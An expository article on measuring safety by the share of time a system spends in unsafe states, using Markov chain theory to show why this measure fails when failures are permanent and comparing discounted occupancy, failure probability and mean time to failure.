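# Time spent in unsafe states as a safety measure when failure is irreversible

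## Markov chains, permanent states and the meanings of "ergodic"

A common measure of a system's safety is its occupancy of the unsafe set, which is the share of its running time spent in states that engineers have chosen to count as failure. Operators of computer services publish this share as downtime, and versions of it appear in control theory, reliability engineering and reinforcement learning, where programs learn behaviour from rewards. The measure suits temporary failures but is much harder to interpret when a failure is permanent, for reasons that the theory of Markov chains explains.

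A web server that is down for about an hour a year has an occupancy of 1/8,760, or roughly 0.011 percent. A customer can plan around that figure because next year will probably be much like this one. A spacecraft that works faultlessly for six years and then permanently loses contact with its operators has an occupancy of zero until the day of the loss. Every hour after that is an hour of failure, so its occupancy rises for as long as it is measured. What could the spacecraft's owner have learned from this figure, and which other measures would have been more useful?

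### A machine with two states

A Markov chain models a system that is in one of a list of states at each time step and moves between them at random. The chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step is called a transition probability. It depends only on the present state (the Markov property), so if we know that the server is up now, the log of past outages does not improve our prediction. Gershwin (2016), in *Markov Processes and Queues*, a set of MIT lecture slides on manufacturing, warns that this property defines a class of models and is not a claim about reality. Real machines wear out, so a modeller who wants to keep the Markov property has to include wear in the state, with "up and new" and "up and worn" as separate states.

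Gershwin's "unreliable machine" has just two states, up and down. At each step a working machine fails with probability $p$, and a broken one returns to service with probability $r$. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the machine is down at step $t$. It is down at the next step if it was down and nobody repaired it, or if it was up and failed:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)\,D_t + p\,(1-D_t)$$

A stationary distribution is an assignment of probabilities to states that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. Here that means a value $D$ with $D_{t+1} = D_t = D$, and the equation reduces to $rD = p(1-D)$. Probability flows out of the down state through repairs exactly as fast as it flows in through failures. Solving for $D$ gives the stationary failure share:

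$$D = \frac{p}{p+r}$$

Subtracting $D$ from both sides of the same recursion shows that the gap between $D_t$ and $D$ is multiplied by $1-p-r$ at every step.

For the server, suppose a step is one minute and an outage lasts ten minutes on average, so $r = 0.1$. A failure roughly every 61 days, or $p \approx 1/87{,}590$, then produces the hour of downtime a year. After 44 minutes, less than one percent of the initial gap is left, whatever state the server started in. The share depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $r$, so six ten-minute outages give the same share as one hour-long outage. Occupancy therefore omits information about the pattern of failures, even when every failure ends. If $r = 0$, the server is never repaired, and the formula gives 1 for every positive $p$.

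### Which states the chain comes back to

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines the standard terms for classifying states. One state is accessible from another if the chain has some chance of eventually reaching it from there, and two states communicate if each is accessible from the other. A set of states is closed if no path leads out of it. A state is recurrent if the chain, having visited it, is certain to return and so keeps returning. It is transient if the chain might never return, in which case the visits eventually stop. An absorbing state is a closed set with a single member, so the chain never leaves once it enters.

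In the machine with $r = 0$, permanent failure is the recurrent state and healthy operation is the transient one, which sounds backwards. A transient state can also last a long time. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day will run for about 2,700 years on average, but its working state is still transient.

Markov chains are named for how their recurrent states group together. A recurrent class is a closed set of states that can all reach one another, and every finite chain has at least one.

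- An *irreducible* chain consists of one recurrent class and nothing else. The machine is irreducible when $p$ and $r$ are both positive.
- A *unichain* has one recurrent class and possibly some transient states as well. The machine with $r = 0$ and positive $p$ is a unichain.
- A *multichain* has two or more recurrent classes. A rocket launch that ends either in a stable orbit for good or in the loss of the craft is one, if both outcomes are absorbing.

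A state is periodic if the chain can return to it only in multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one, and aperiodic otherwise. The two-state machine is periodic only when $p = r = 1$, because it then alternates between up and down forever.

*A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2022) states as a theorem that a chain has a unique stationary distribution if and only if it is irreducible. The "only if" half is too strong. One of the tutorial's own illustrations is a chain whose transient states drain into a single closed class, and the tutorial correctly gives it exactly one stationary distribution. The machine with $r = 0$ is another counterexample. Its only stationary distribution puts all the weight on "down", so a unique long-run failure share is no evidence that a system can recover.

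Whether a failure is absorbing also depends on how the modeller defines the system and its states. A lost spacecraft keeps tumbling through different physical conditions, so a detailed model would show a closed set of states instead of one. Merging them into a single "lost" state does no harm if the question is only whether the craft comes back. The choice of which system to model has larger consequences. If an operator replaces every lost craft, a model of whether a craft is in service can have a positive $r$, although no lost craft ever returns.

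### The ergodic theorem

The result that makes occupancy worth measuring is the ergodic theorem. In words: in an irreducible chain with finitely many states, the fraction of time that a single run spends in any set of states settles down, with probability one, to the stationary probability of that set, wherever the run began. For an unsafe set $U$, with $X_n$ the state at step $n$ and $\pi_j$ the stationary probability of state $j$,

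$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}[X_n \in U] \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{j \in U} \pi_j \qquad \text{as } N \to \infty,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[X_n \in U]$ equals 1 on unsafe steps and 0 on the rest.

The lecture notes *Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* give the limit for each state as one divided by the mean time between visits to it. For the machine, a step spent down is followed by another down step with probability $1-r$. With probability $r$ the machine comes up instead, and then takes another $1/p$ steps on average to fail. The mean time between down steps is therefore $1 + r/p$, and its reciprocal is $p/(p+r)$, as before.

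In *Markov chains revisited*, Kuntz (2020) proves that one run is enough by using what he calls the regenerative property. Each time the chain returns to a given recurrent state, it starts afresh, since nothing in its past affects what comes next. The stretches between returns are therefore independent and follow the same probability law. One long run thus amounts to many short experiments, to which the ordinary law of large numbers applies.

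An observer can therefore estimate the server's long-run failure share by logging one server instead of a thousand, provided the log is long enough to contain a fair number of outages. With the figures above, a one-year log holds about six outages and leaves a typical error of around 56 percent of the true share. A ten-year log reduces that error to about 18 percent. The spacecraft's owner can't use this method, because the craft never returns to service after failing, so its log can hold at most one failure.

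Kuntz also proves a version of the theorem that does not require irreducibility. The time shares still converge in every run of a finite chain, but the limit is the stationary distribution of whichever closed class that run enters. If the launch succeeds with probability 0.95, the long-run share of time in the "lost" state is either 0 or 1 in any one run, and 0.05 appears only as the average over many launches.

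### One word for several properties

Writers use "ergodic" for at least three different things, and a statement that is true of one is often false of another.

In the oldest use relevant here, an ergodic chain is one that is irreducible and aperiodic, which guarantees that the probability of being in each state at a late step converges to its stationary value. The ergodic theorem, which concerns long-run shares of time, does not require aperiodicity. The alternating machine spends exactly half its time down in the long run, as *Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* points out for the same two-state example, but its chance of being down at the millionth step is 0 or 1, depending on where it started. It therefore has well-defined long-run time shares without being an ergodic chain. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the definition of "ergodic" in ergodic theory also omits aperiodicity. *Large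 Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) keeps aperiodicity but does not require irreducibility. It defines an "ergodic unichain" as one aperiodic recurrent class together with transient states, and a machine that breaks once and stays broken meets that definition.

The second use applies to controlled systems. A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions to each state, and the action affects the probabilities of what follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a policy that does not change over time, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, so one decision process contains a family of chains. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a decision process ergodic if *some* policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, they say that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", which many learning methods assume.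 They give the counterexample of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. "Communicating" is a less ambiguous name for this property, and *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the notion to Bather in 1973.

Much of the current literature uses "ergodic" in a far stricter sense. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), a decision process is ergodic if *every* policy that stays fixed over time produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses Kallenberg's 2002 definition, which also covers every such policy, or at least every deterministic one, but does not require aperiodicity.

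The two-state machine illustrates the difference between "some" and "every" if an operator can choose whether to repair it. Under the policy "always repair", the machine moves back and forth between up and down, so the process is communicating. Under "never repair", the down state is absorbing, so the process is not ergodic in the stricter sense. The weaker property is the relevant one for irreversible failure, because a failure is irreversible when no available policy restores the earlier situation, and a communicating process by definition contains no such failure. A machine that is never repaired stays down, but its failure is still reversible because the operator could repair it.

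A *weakly communicating* process has one closed set of states within which some policy leads from any state to any other, plus states that are transient under every policy. Unlike the stricter communicating condition, this allows permanent failure. If every available action carries some risk of breaking the machine and none repairs it, the process is weakly communicating, because "down" is the closed set and "up" is transient under every policy. A decision process is *unichain* if every fixed policy gives a unichain, which is also true of this machine. Dewanto and Gallagher reserve *multichain* for processes in which at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes, while *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses it for any decision process.

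The third use concerns averages. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a process of rewards ergodic when the average along one infinitely long run equals the average over infinitely many runs at a single step. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and every other step as 0, the first average is the occupancy of one system, and the second is the fraction of a large fleet that is in an unsafe state at a given moment. Their strong definition requires the two averages to be equal at every step from the start, while a looser, "asymptotic" definition requires this only in the limit of late steps.

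When failure is permanent, these two definitions give different answers. In a fleet of unrepairable machines that all start out working, the fraction down rises from zero towards one, whereas each machine's long-run average is one, so strong ergodicity fails but asymptotic ergodicity holds. Baumann and colleagues prove that any aperiodic unichain is asymptotically ergodic, and a chain with one absorbing state that the system is certain to reach is an aperiodic unichain. Yet in the same article they list absorbing "fatal states" among the things that break ergodicity, with the example of a delivery robot that someone may destroy. The two claims are compatible only if the second refers to the strong definition. Under the asymptotic definition, a fleet in which every robot is eventually destroyed is ergodic, because the average over time and the average over robots agree in the long run. The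 rocket launch isn't ergodic even under the asymptotic definition, because 5 percent of craft are lost at every late step but no single craft is lost 5 percent of the time.

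## The fraction of time in unsafe states, and what it says when failure is permanent

Occupancy behaves differently depending on what follows a failure. This affects how misleading an average like the rocket fleet's 5 percent can be. Permanent failure may be certain to happen eventually, or the system may end in either permanent failure or permanent safety. A disaster may also be over within an hour and leave the system running as before, or someone may restart the system after each failure.

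### Two formulas for occupancy

Let $U$ be the unsafe set and $X_n$ the state at step $n$. The long-run occupancy of a single run is the limit of its share of unsafe steps:

$$L = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}[X_n \in U]$$

$L$ is random, because two runs of the same system can settle at different shares. Its average over runs, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, is the expected long-run occupancy.

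Discounted occupancy gives later steps less weight. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, step $n$ has weight $\gamma^n$:

$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n\, \mathbf{1}[X_n \in U]\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step 100 steps from now counts about 37 percent as much as the present one, and a step 1,000 steps from now about 0.004 percent. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add to one, so $L_\gamma$ is a share between 0 and 1. Many researchers leave that factor out. For example, *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines its occupancy measure as the expected discounted number of visits, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

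The normalised discounted total tends to the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1 (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*). The discounted total therefore describes the near future when $\gamma$ is small and the long run when $\gamma$ is very close to 1.

### Harm that builds up while a failure lasts

Occupancy is the right measure when each unsafe step does the same amount of harm and the harm stops as soon as the system leaves the unsafe set. Suppose a factory chimney exceeds the legal limit for a pollutant 3 percent of the time, by 2 kilograms an hour. The excess then averages 0.06 kilograms an hour, or about 526 kilograms a year. Whether the hours of violation are scattered or consecutive doesn't matter, unless the pollutant only does damage above a certain dose.

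The fraction of time in unsafe states is also stable when failures are repairable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an engine-replacement problem in which the engine is good two thirds of the time under the best policy. The effect of the engine's initial condition halves at every step, so the share is close to two thirds over almost any long stretch of operation.

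*Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) lists practical uses of limits on long-run shares of time. Aircraft maintenance plans have to keep the long-run failure rate of components below a threshold, and operators of communication networks limit average delay and lost packets. In both uses the system returns to normal after a failure, because a mechanic replaces the worn part or the network sends the next packet. Earlier planning methods for such limits depended on this recovery. One assumed that every deterministic policy produces an ergodic chain, which rules out permanent failure.

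### Permanent failure that is certain to come

Suppose now that failure is absorbing and that a working system fails at each step with the same hazard $h$. Let $\tau$ be the first-passage time, the step at which the system first enters the unsafe set. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-h)^n$, which tends to zero, so $\tau$ is finite with probability one. Every step from $\tau$ onwards is unsafe, so a run of $N$ steps contains $N-\tau$ unsafe ones, and their share, $(N-\tau)/N$, tends to 1 as $N$ grows.

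The long-run occupancy is exactly 1 for every hazard above zero. If a step is one second, this includes a system with $h = 10^{-3}$, which lasts 17 minutes on average, and one with $h = 10^{-12}$, which lasts about 32,000 years.

The argument doesn't require a constant hazard. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a benchmark for robots that learn without resets, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) write the survival probability as a product $(1-\varepsilon_0)(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is the hazard at step $n$. The product tends to zero whenever the hazard stays above some positive floor, but it can stay above zero if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, if the hazard runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the system has an even chance of surviving forever. A system that keeps learning might reduce its hazard this way, but a finite chain with fixed probabilities cannot if failure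 is reachable from every state.

Researchers already use chains of this type for AI agents. *SafetyDrift* (2026) sorts the steps of agents' runs into five risk levels, from safe to violated, and estimates the transition probabilities from 2,375 observed transitions in 285 runs. An agent at the "mild" level has a 13 percent chance of a violation at the next step, and no agent leaves the violated state. If violation is reachable from all five levels, the long-run share of time in violation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the 13 percent were 0.13 percent. The runs also average only about eight transitions, so the long-run share describes them poorly.

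Long-run occupancy distinguishes a hazard of zero from a positive one. Baumann and colleagues give their delivery robot a choice between a direct route through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance per trip that someone destroys it, and a slower route with no such risk. The long-run share of time spent destroyed is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the slower one, which ranks them sensibly. But a third route with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destruction per trip would also score 1, even though a robot making one trip an hour would last 114 million years on average.

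Of course, nobody operates a robot forever. Over a window of $N$ steps the expected share of unsafe steps does depend on the hazard:

$$1 - \frac{1-(1-h)^N}{hN}$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ this gives 0.90 when $h = 10^{-3}$ and about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ when $h = 10^{-12}$, so a finite window restores the distinction between the two values of $h$. When $hN$ is small, the expected share is about $hN/2$, half the probability of failing within the window, because failures come halfway through on average. The expected share therefore combines the probability of failure with its timing. A 10 percent chance of failing at the very start and a 20 percent chance of failing at the midpoint both give an expected share of 10 percent.

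Mathematicians have a tie-breaker for policies with equal long-run averages. Dewanto and Gallagher call the long-run average "underselective", and illustrate this with a two-state problem in which every fixed policy earns exactly −1 per step in the long run. Their tie-breaker is the *bias*, the expected total by which a run's rewards differ from the long-run average before the run settles down. Apply it to permanent failure, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. The long-run average cost is 1, each step before failure costs 0, and so each such step contributes $0 - 1 = -1$. The bias is therefore

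$$-\mathbb{E}[\tau] = -\frac{1}{h}$$

or −1,000 for the first system and minus a trillion for the second. The tie-breaker recovers the lost information, and what it recovers is the mean time to the first failure.

### Why the two averages still agree

If a group of people keeps playing Russian roulette, the share of the group that has died tends to one, and so does the share of time that any single player spends dead. Because these limits are the same, a lack of ergodicity doesn't explain the uninformative score, although the literature can suggest that it does. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), presents Russian roulette as an example of "ergodicity-breaking" and compares it to absorbing barriers. If many people play one round each, one in six dies, whereas one person who plays forever dies with probability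 one. This comparison changes the number of rounds as well as the number of players. If the whole group keeps playing, 84 percent are dead after ten rounds and about 99 percent after 25.

A process in which permanent failure is certain to come is therefore asymptotically ergodic, as the unichain theorem of Baumann and colleagues implies. The time average for one system and the average across a fleet eventually agree, but this can take a very long time. With a failure probability of $h = 10^{-12}$ per step, half of a large fleet is still working after 690 billion steps.

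The correction matters because the two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the averages disagreed, an engineer could use the relevant one. But both equal 1 for every positive hazard, so neither measures how dangerous the system is, and choosing between them would not help.

### A building that can collapse only once

Earthquake engineers face the same problem. In *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, Nardin, Marelli and colleagues (2026) model a building as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which transitions have rates per year instead of probabilities per step. The building can be undamaged, damaged to some degree, or collapsed. Earthquakes move it towards worse states and repairs move it back, but no repair leads out of collapse. The long-run distribution is therefore $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$, with all the probability on collapse, which they say "provides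 no insight into the system's operational life".

They replace it with two measures. The first is the probability $F$ that the building collapses within a given period, such as 50 years. As is customary in their field, they convert $F$ into a reliability index $\beta = -\Phi^{-1}(F)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An index of 1 corresponds to a collapse probability of 16 percent, and an index of 2 to 2.3 percent. The second measure is the expected share of time that the building is undamaged, given that it is still standing at the end of the period. This is an occupancy restricted to the states between which the building can move back and forth.

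The two measures can come apart sharply. For a three-storey braced steel frame exposed to the earthquake hazard of L'Aquila in central Italy, Nardin and colleagues compare fast and slow repairs over 50 years:

| Median repair time | Share of time damaged, if still standing | Reliability index | Implied collapse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6% | 0.998 | 16% |
| 365 days | 6.9% | 0.960 | 17% |

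The separately tabulated state probabilities put collapse at 18 and 19 percent, but the difference between fast and slow repair is the same. Faster repair cuts the time spent damaged by a factor of eleven but barely changes the chance of collapse. An owner who tracked only the time spent damaged would conclude that safety had improved greatly when it had barely changed.

How far this generalises depends on how vulnerable a damaged building is. If damage made collapse ten times as likely, a frame that was damaged 7 percent of the time would collapse 63 percent more often than one that was never damaged, and quick repairs would prevent many collapses. For comparison, the paper reports a collapse probability of about 2 percent for a version of the frame on isolating bearings. That figure is only illustrative, because the team estimated this version's vulnerability by shifting the original frame's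 curves by hand.

The condition "if still standing" also needs care, because a brittle building that collapses without any earlier minor damage would have a perfect record until then. Nardin and colleagues allow for such buildings by plotting the two measures on separate axes, with one corner of the diagram for structures that recover well but collapse often.

### Two permanent outcomes

The picture changes if the system can also reach permanent safety. Suppose that at each step it fails for good with probability $h$ and reaches a permanently safe state with probability $s$. A spacecraft might do the latter by settling into a stable orbit. The probability that failure comes first is $h/(h+s)$. In a run that fails, $L = 1$, and in a run that reaches safety, $L = 0$, so

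$$\mathbb{E}[L] = 1 \cdot \frac{h}{h+s} + 0 \cdot \frac{s}{h+s} = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

The expected long-run occupancy equals the probability of ever failing. With $s = 0.01$, it is 9 percent for $h = 10^{-3}$ and about one in ten billion for $h = 10^{-12}$. Occupancy could not distinguish these values of $h$ when failure was certain, but it can when there is an exit to safety, even one that takes a hundred steps on average to find.

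Each run gives only a 0 or a 1, so an estimate of the rocket's 5 percent loss rate from 100 launches would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, and watching the surviving craft for longer would not reduce that error. The figure also doesn't show when a craft was lost, so one lost in its first minute and one lost after forty years of service both count as 1.

The planning method of Atia and colleagues handles chains of this kind, but the same limit can mean very different things for different systems. Suppose a designer requires a system to spend at most 5 percent of its time in the failed state over the long run. A web server can then be down for 72 minutes a day. For the spacecraft, a policy that permanently loses one craft in twenty also meets the requirement.

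### A disaster that is over in an hour

Some failures are irreversible even though the system soon works normally again. Suppose an intruder spends an hour in a hospital's network copying patient records and then leaves. The computers run as before, but the records can't be made secret again. If the hospital's engineers count "intruder in the network" as the unsafe state, one such hour in ten years gives an occupancy of about 0.0011 percent, a tenth of the figure for a web server that is down for an hour a year.

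The long-run score is exactly zero. Those particular records can be stolen only once, so the theft is a transient state, with ordinary operation before and after it. As the total number of hours grows, the fraction taken up by one unsafe hour approaches zero, which is the score of a hospital that never loses its records. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes the same effect for costs, where the finite cost of passing through transient states becomes negligible in an infinite average. *Approximate discounting-free policy evaluation from transient and recurrent states* (2022) adds that choosing a policy only for its long-run average does not distinguish good actions from bad ones in transient states. Training an agent to minimise long-run occupancy would therefore give it no reason to prevent the theft.

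Discounting the time spent in unsafe states does not help much. A single unsafe step contributes at most $1-\gamma$ to the discounted occupancy, or 0.0001 when $\gamma = 0.9999$. Raising $\gamma$ to give the future more weight makes this maximum even smaller.

Much of the trouble comes from the choice of unsafe set. If the engineers count "the records are no longer secret" as unsafe, the theft puts the system in an absorbing state, whose occupancy is 1 from then on. They have to include the history in the model, because the computers look the same before and after the theft. A log that records only the machines' present condition cannot supply that history.

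Another remedy, from Atia and colleagues, is to set separate limits on the expected number of visits to transient states. An event that lasts exactly one step and happens at most once has either 0 visits or 1, so the expected number of visits equals the probability that it happens. A limit of 0.001 visits then means a chance of at most one in a thousand. For longer events, we have to divide the expected number of visits by the average duration to get the probability. If a theft takes ten steps, a probability of 0.001 gives 0.01 expected visits. A faster theft would lower the hospital's count even if it were just as likely to happen.

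### Systems that testers revive

In most tests, failure isn't the end. An engineer picks up the fallen robot or restarts the simulation, and the trial continues. With such resets the system is the repairable machine again, and if $r$ is the chance per step that a failed system gets its reset, the long-run occupancy is

$$L = \frac{h}{h+r}$$

If the reset always comes at the next step, $r = 1$ and $L$ is almost equal to $h$. Occupancy now changes smoothly with the hazard, so hazards of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-12}$ get very different scores. But occupancy also depends on how quickly the testers reset the system. With $h = 10^{-3}$, the share of time spent failed is 9 percent if a reset takes 100 steps on average and 0.1 percent if it takes one step, so a laboratory could improve its score by a factor of 91 just by resetting sooner.

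A test result of this kind can still be useful if the reader converts it to a hazard, $h = rL/(1-L)$. A system that spends 0.1 percent of its test time in failure, with immediate resets, has a hazard of about 0.001 per step. If nobody can revive it in service, its chance of lasting 10,000 steps is about 0.005 percent. The conversion assumes that the hazard is the same in service as in testing, but tests seldom reach the conditions that develop only after a long uninterrupted run, because each reset returns the system to its starting state.

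A calculation method can also assume resets. Nardin and colleagues observe that the usual framework for assessing earthquake risk implicitly treats a structure as restored to its undamaged state immediately after every damaging event. This approximation is tolerable for cracked plaster but poor for a collapsed building.

Shaik and Venkataraman tested the effect of resets. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, and an object that fell off was out of reach for good. They measured the fraction of evaluation runs that ended in this irrecoverable state. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the fraction rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for arms that learned without resets but stayed at zero for arms that learned with them.

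A second version of the task added a shelf just below the edge of the table, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended irrecoverably because the shelf caught everything. A safety measure that counted falls would therefore have given the same score to this version, where every fall was harmless, and to the original, where nearly every run ended in permanent failure.

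The zero for arms trained with resets is harder to interpret. In another task from the same benchmark, motor fatigue can permanently lock a four-legged robot's leg joints, but the resets come before the joints fail. The good result in that task reflects the reset schedule as much as the robot's behaviour.

### Treating failure as final and discounting

The most promising way to repair occupancy combines two changes. The first is to count every step after the first failure as unsafe, even if the physical system recovers. *EigenSafe* (2025) does this for robots by recording a permanent failure when a robot first leaves its set of allowed states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformation with the same effect in a proof. In the transformed system, the probability of being in an unsafe state at the final step equals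 the original system's probability of having entered one at any time. This solves the problem with the stolen records, because a disaster that lasts an hour now counts from its first moment onwards.

The second change is to discount, so that the score does not end up at 1 for every hazard. Once failure is absorbing, step $n$ is unsafe exactly when $n \ge \tau$. The discounted occupancy becomes a geometric series:

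$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=\tau}^{\infty}\gamma^n\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma^\tau}{1-\gamma}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$$

with $\gamma^\tau$ taken as 0 if the system never fails.

This quantity has a simple interpretation. Imagine a random deadline $T$, independent of the system, with $P(T = k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. The chance that the deadline has not passed before step $k$ is $P(T \ge k) = \gamma^k$. Adding up over the possible failure times gives

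$$P(\tau \le T) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(\tau = k)\,\gamma^k = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$$

Normalised discounted occupancy is therefore the probability that the system fails no later than a random deadline. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same identity for a robot's safe arrival at a target region, and the same algebra applies to failure. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) had already used this kind of random deadline to explain how the choice of discount factor affects the outcome. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that an episode continues for another step.

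For a system with constant hazard $h$ that starts out working, the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] = \frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma+\gamma h}$$

The average deadline is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Some values:

| Hazard per step | $\gamma = 0.99$ (average deadline 99 steps) | $\gamma = 0.9999$ (9,999 steps) | $\gamma = 0.999999$ (about a million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
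| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

With the repair, the three systems no longer have the same score, but each score depends heavily on $\gamma$. A hazard of $10^{-4}$ looks like a 1 percent risk with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 50 percent risk with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

If hazards are constant, the safer system ranks as safer for every $\gamma$. If hazards change over time, the ranking can depend on $\gamma$. For example, one system might have a 2 percent chance of failing at its first step and no risk afterwards, which gives it a 98 percent chance of never failing. A second system with a hazard of $10^{-4}$ at every step is certain to fail eventually. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first scores 0.020 and the second 0.0098, so the second appears to be twice as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the first still scores 0.020, but the second scores 0.50.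 The order changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.995.

A low discount factor also gives almost no weight to distant failures. If a system is certain to fail at step 10,000, its score is 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.9999$ and about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ with $\gamma = 0.99$.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ approaches the probability of ever failing. That probability is the right measure for a spacecraft that may reach a stable orbit, but when failure is certain it is 1 for every hazard, so choosing a $\gamma$ very close to 1 brings back the original problem. In the two-state problem that Dewanto and Gallagher use, discounting picks the better policy only if $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11, but if $\gamma$ is too close to 1, a computer's rounding errors hide the difference between policies. They add that the lower threshold is hard to estimate when the dynamics are unknown.

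The discount factor $\gamma$ therefore has to be chosen according to how long the system needs to survive, but in practice it is often chosen for a different reason. For example, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* introduces a discount factor because the repeated calculation in its learning method might not converge without one. A value that makes the calculation converge need not correspond to any period that the system's users care about.

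Treating failure as permanent also overstates downtime when failures are temporary. For the web server with a ten-minute outage about every 61 days, counting the first outage as permanent raises the score from 0.011 percent to 10 percent, using one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.9999$ (an average deadline of about a week). The higher score is a fair estimate of the chance of an outage before the deadline, but it is far above the fraction of time the server is down. Engineers using this method therefore have to decide beforehand which failures are irreversible, and keep ordinary occupancy for the rest.

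When a mission has a fixed length, using a random deadline distorts the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the deadline has a 10 percent chance of falling within the first 1,000 steps and a 5 percent chance of falling after step 30,000. A system with a hazard of $10^{-4}$ per step fails before such a deadline with probability 0.50, but fails during a mission of exactly 10,000 steps with probability 0.63.

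## The time and probability of the first failure

The direct way to judge the safety of a fixed-length mission is to calculate the probability that the system fails before the mission ends. This probability depends only on when the system first enters the unsafe set, not on whether or how quickly it recovers, so it means the same thing for permanent and temporary failures.

### Survival and hazard

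With $\tau$ again as the first-passage time, the failure probability over a horizon of $N$ steps is $P(\tau \le N)$, and the survival probability is its complement, $S_N = P(\tau > N)$. The hazard at step $n$ is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far:

$$h_n = P(\tau = n+1 \mid \tau > n)$$

The survival probability is again a product over the steps:

$$S_N = (1-h_0)(1-h_1)\cdots(1-h_{N-1})$$

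We can also recover the hazards from the survival curve, because $h_n = 1 - S_{n+1}/S_n$. If 900 of 1,000 new pumps are still working after one year and 855 after two, the hazard was 10 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second.

The mean first-passage time, which engineers also call the mean time to failure, is the sum of the whole survival curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = S_0 + S_1 + S_2 + \cdots$$

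Each step adds one to the lifetime of every system still working when the step begins, so the average lifetime is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that a system is still working at the start of the step. Many different survival curves have the same average lifetime.

### Calculating them for a small chain

The calculation again treats failure as absorbing, even if the real system can recover. In *First Passage Value*, Saglam and Byl (2018) similarly end a game at the first two heads in a row, using a coin that lands heads 1 percent of the time.

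Suppose that a spacecraft is either running normally, running on its backup systems, or lost, and that a step is one day. A craft running normally switches to backup with probability 0.01 and is never lost directly. A craft on backup returns to normal with probability 0.09 and is lost with probability 0.01. Let $Q$ hold the transition probabilities among the two states in which the craft still works, with "normal" first:

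$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.09 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row adds up to only 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the chance of loss.

An entry of $Q^n$ is the probability of being in a particular working state after $n$ steps without having failed, so the row sums of $Q^n$ are the survival probabilities. Adding these matrices over all steps gives the expected number of visits to each working state before failure. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, proves that the infinite sum equals an inverse, called the fundamental matrix:

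$$I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

The proof multiplies the first $n+1$ terms by $I-Q$. All but two terms cancel, which leaves $I - Q^{n+1}$, and $Q^{n+1}$ shrinks to zero because the craft can reach the lost state from either working state. For the spacecraft,

$$(I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & -0.01 \\ -0.09 & 0.10 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 100 \\ 900 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

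A craft that starts in the normal state spends an average of 1,000 days there and 100 on backup before it is lost, so its mean time to failure is 1,100 days. A craft that starts on backup lasts 1,000 days on average.

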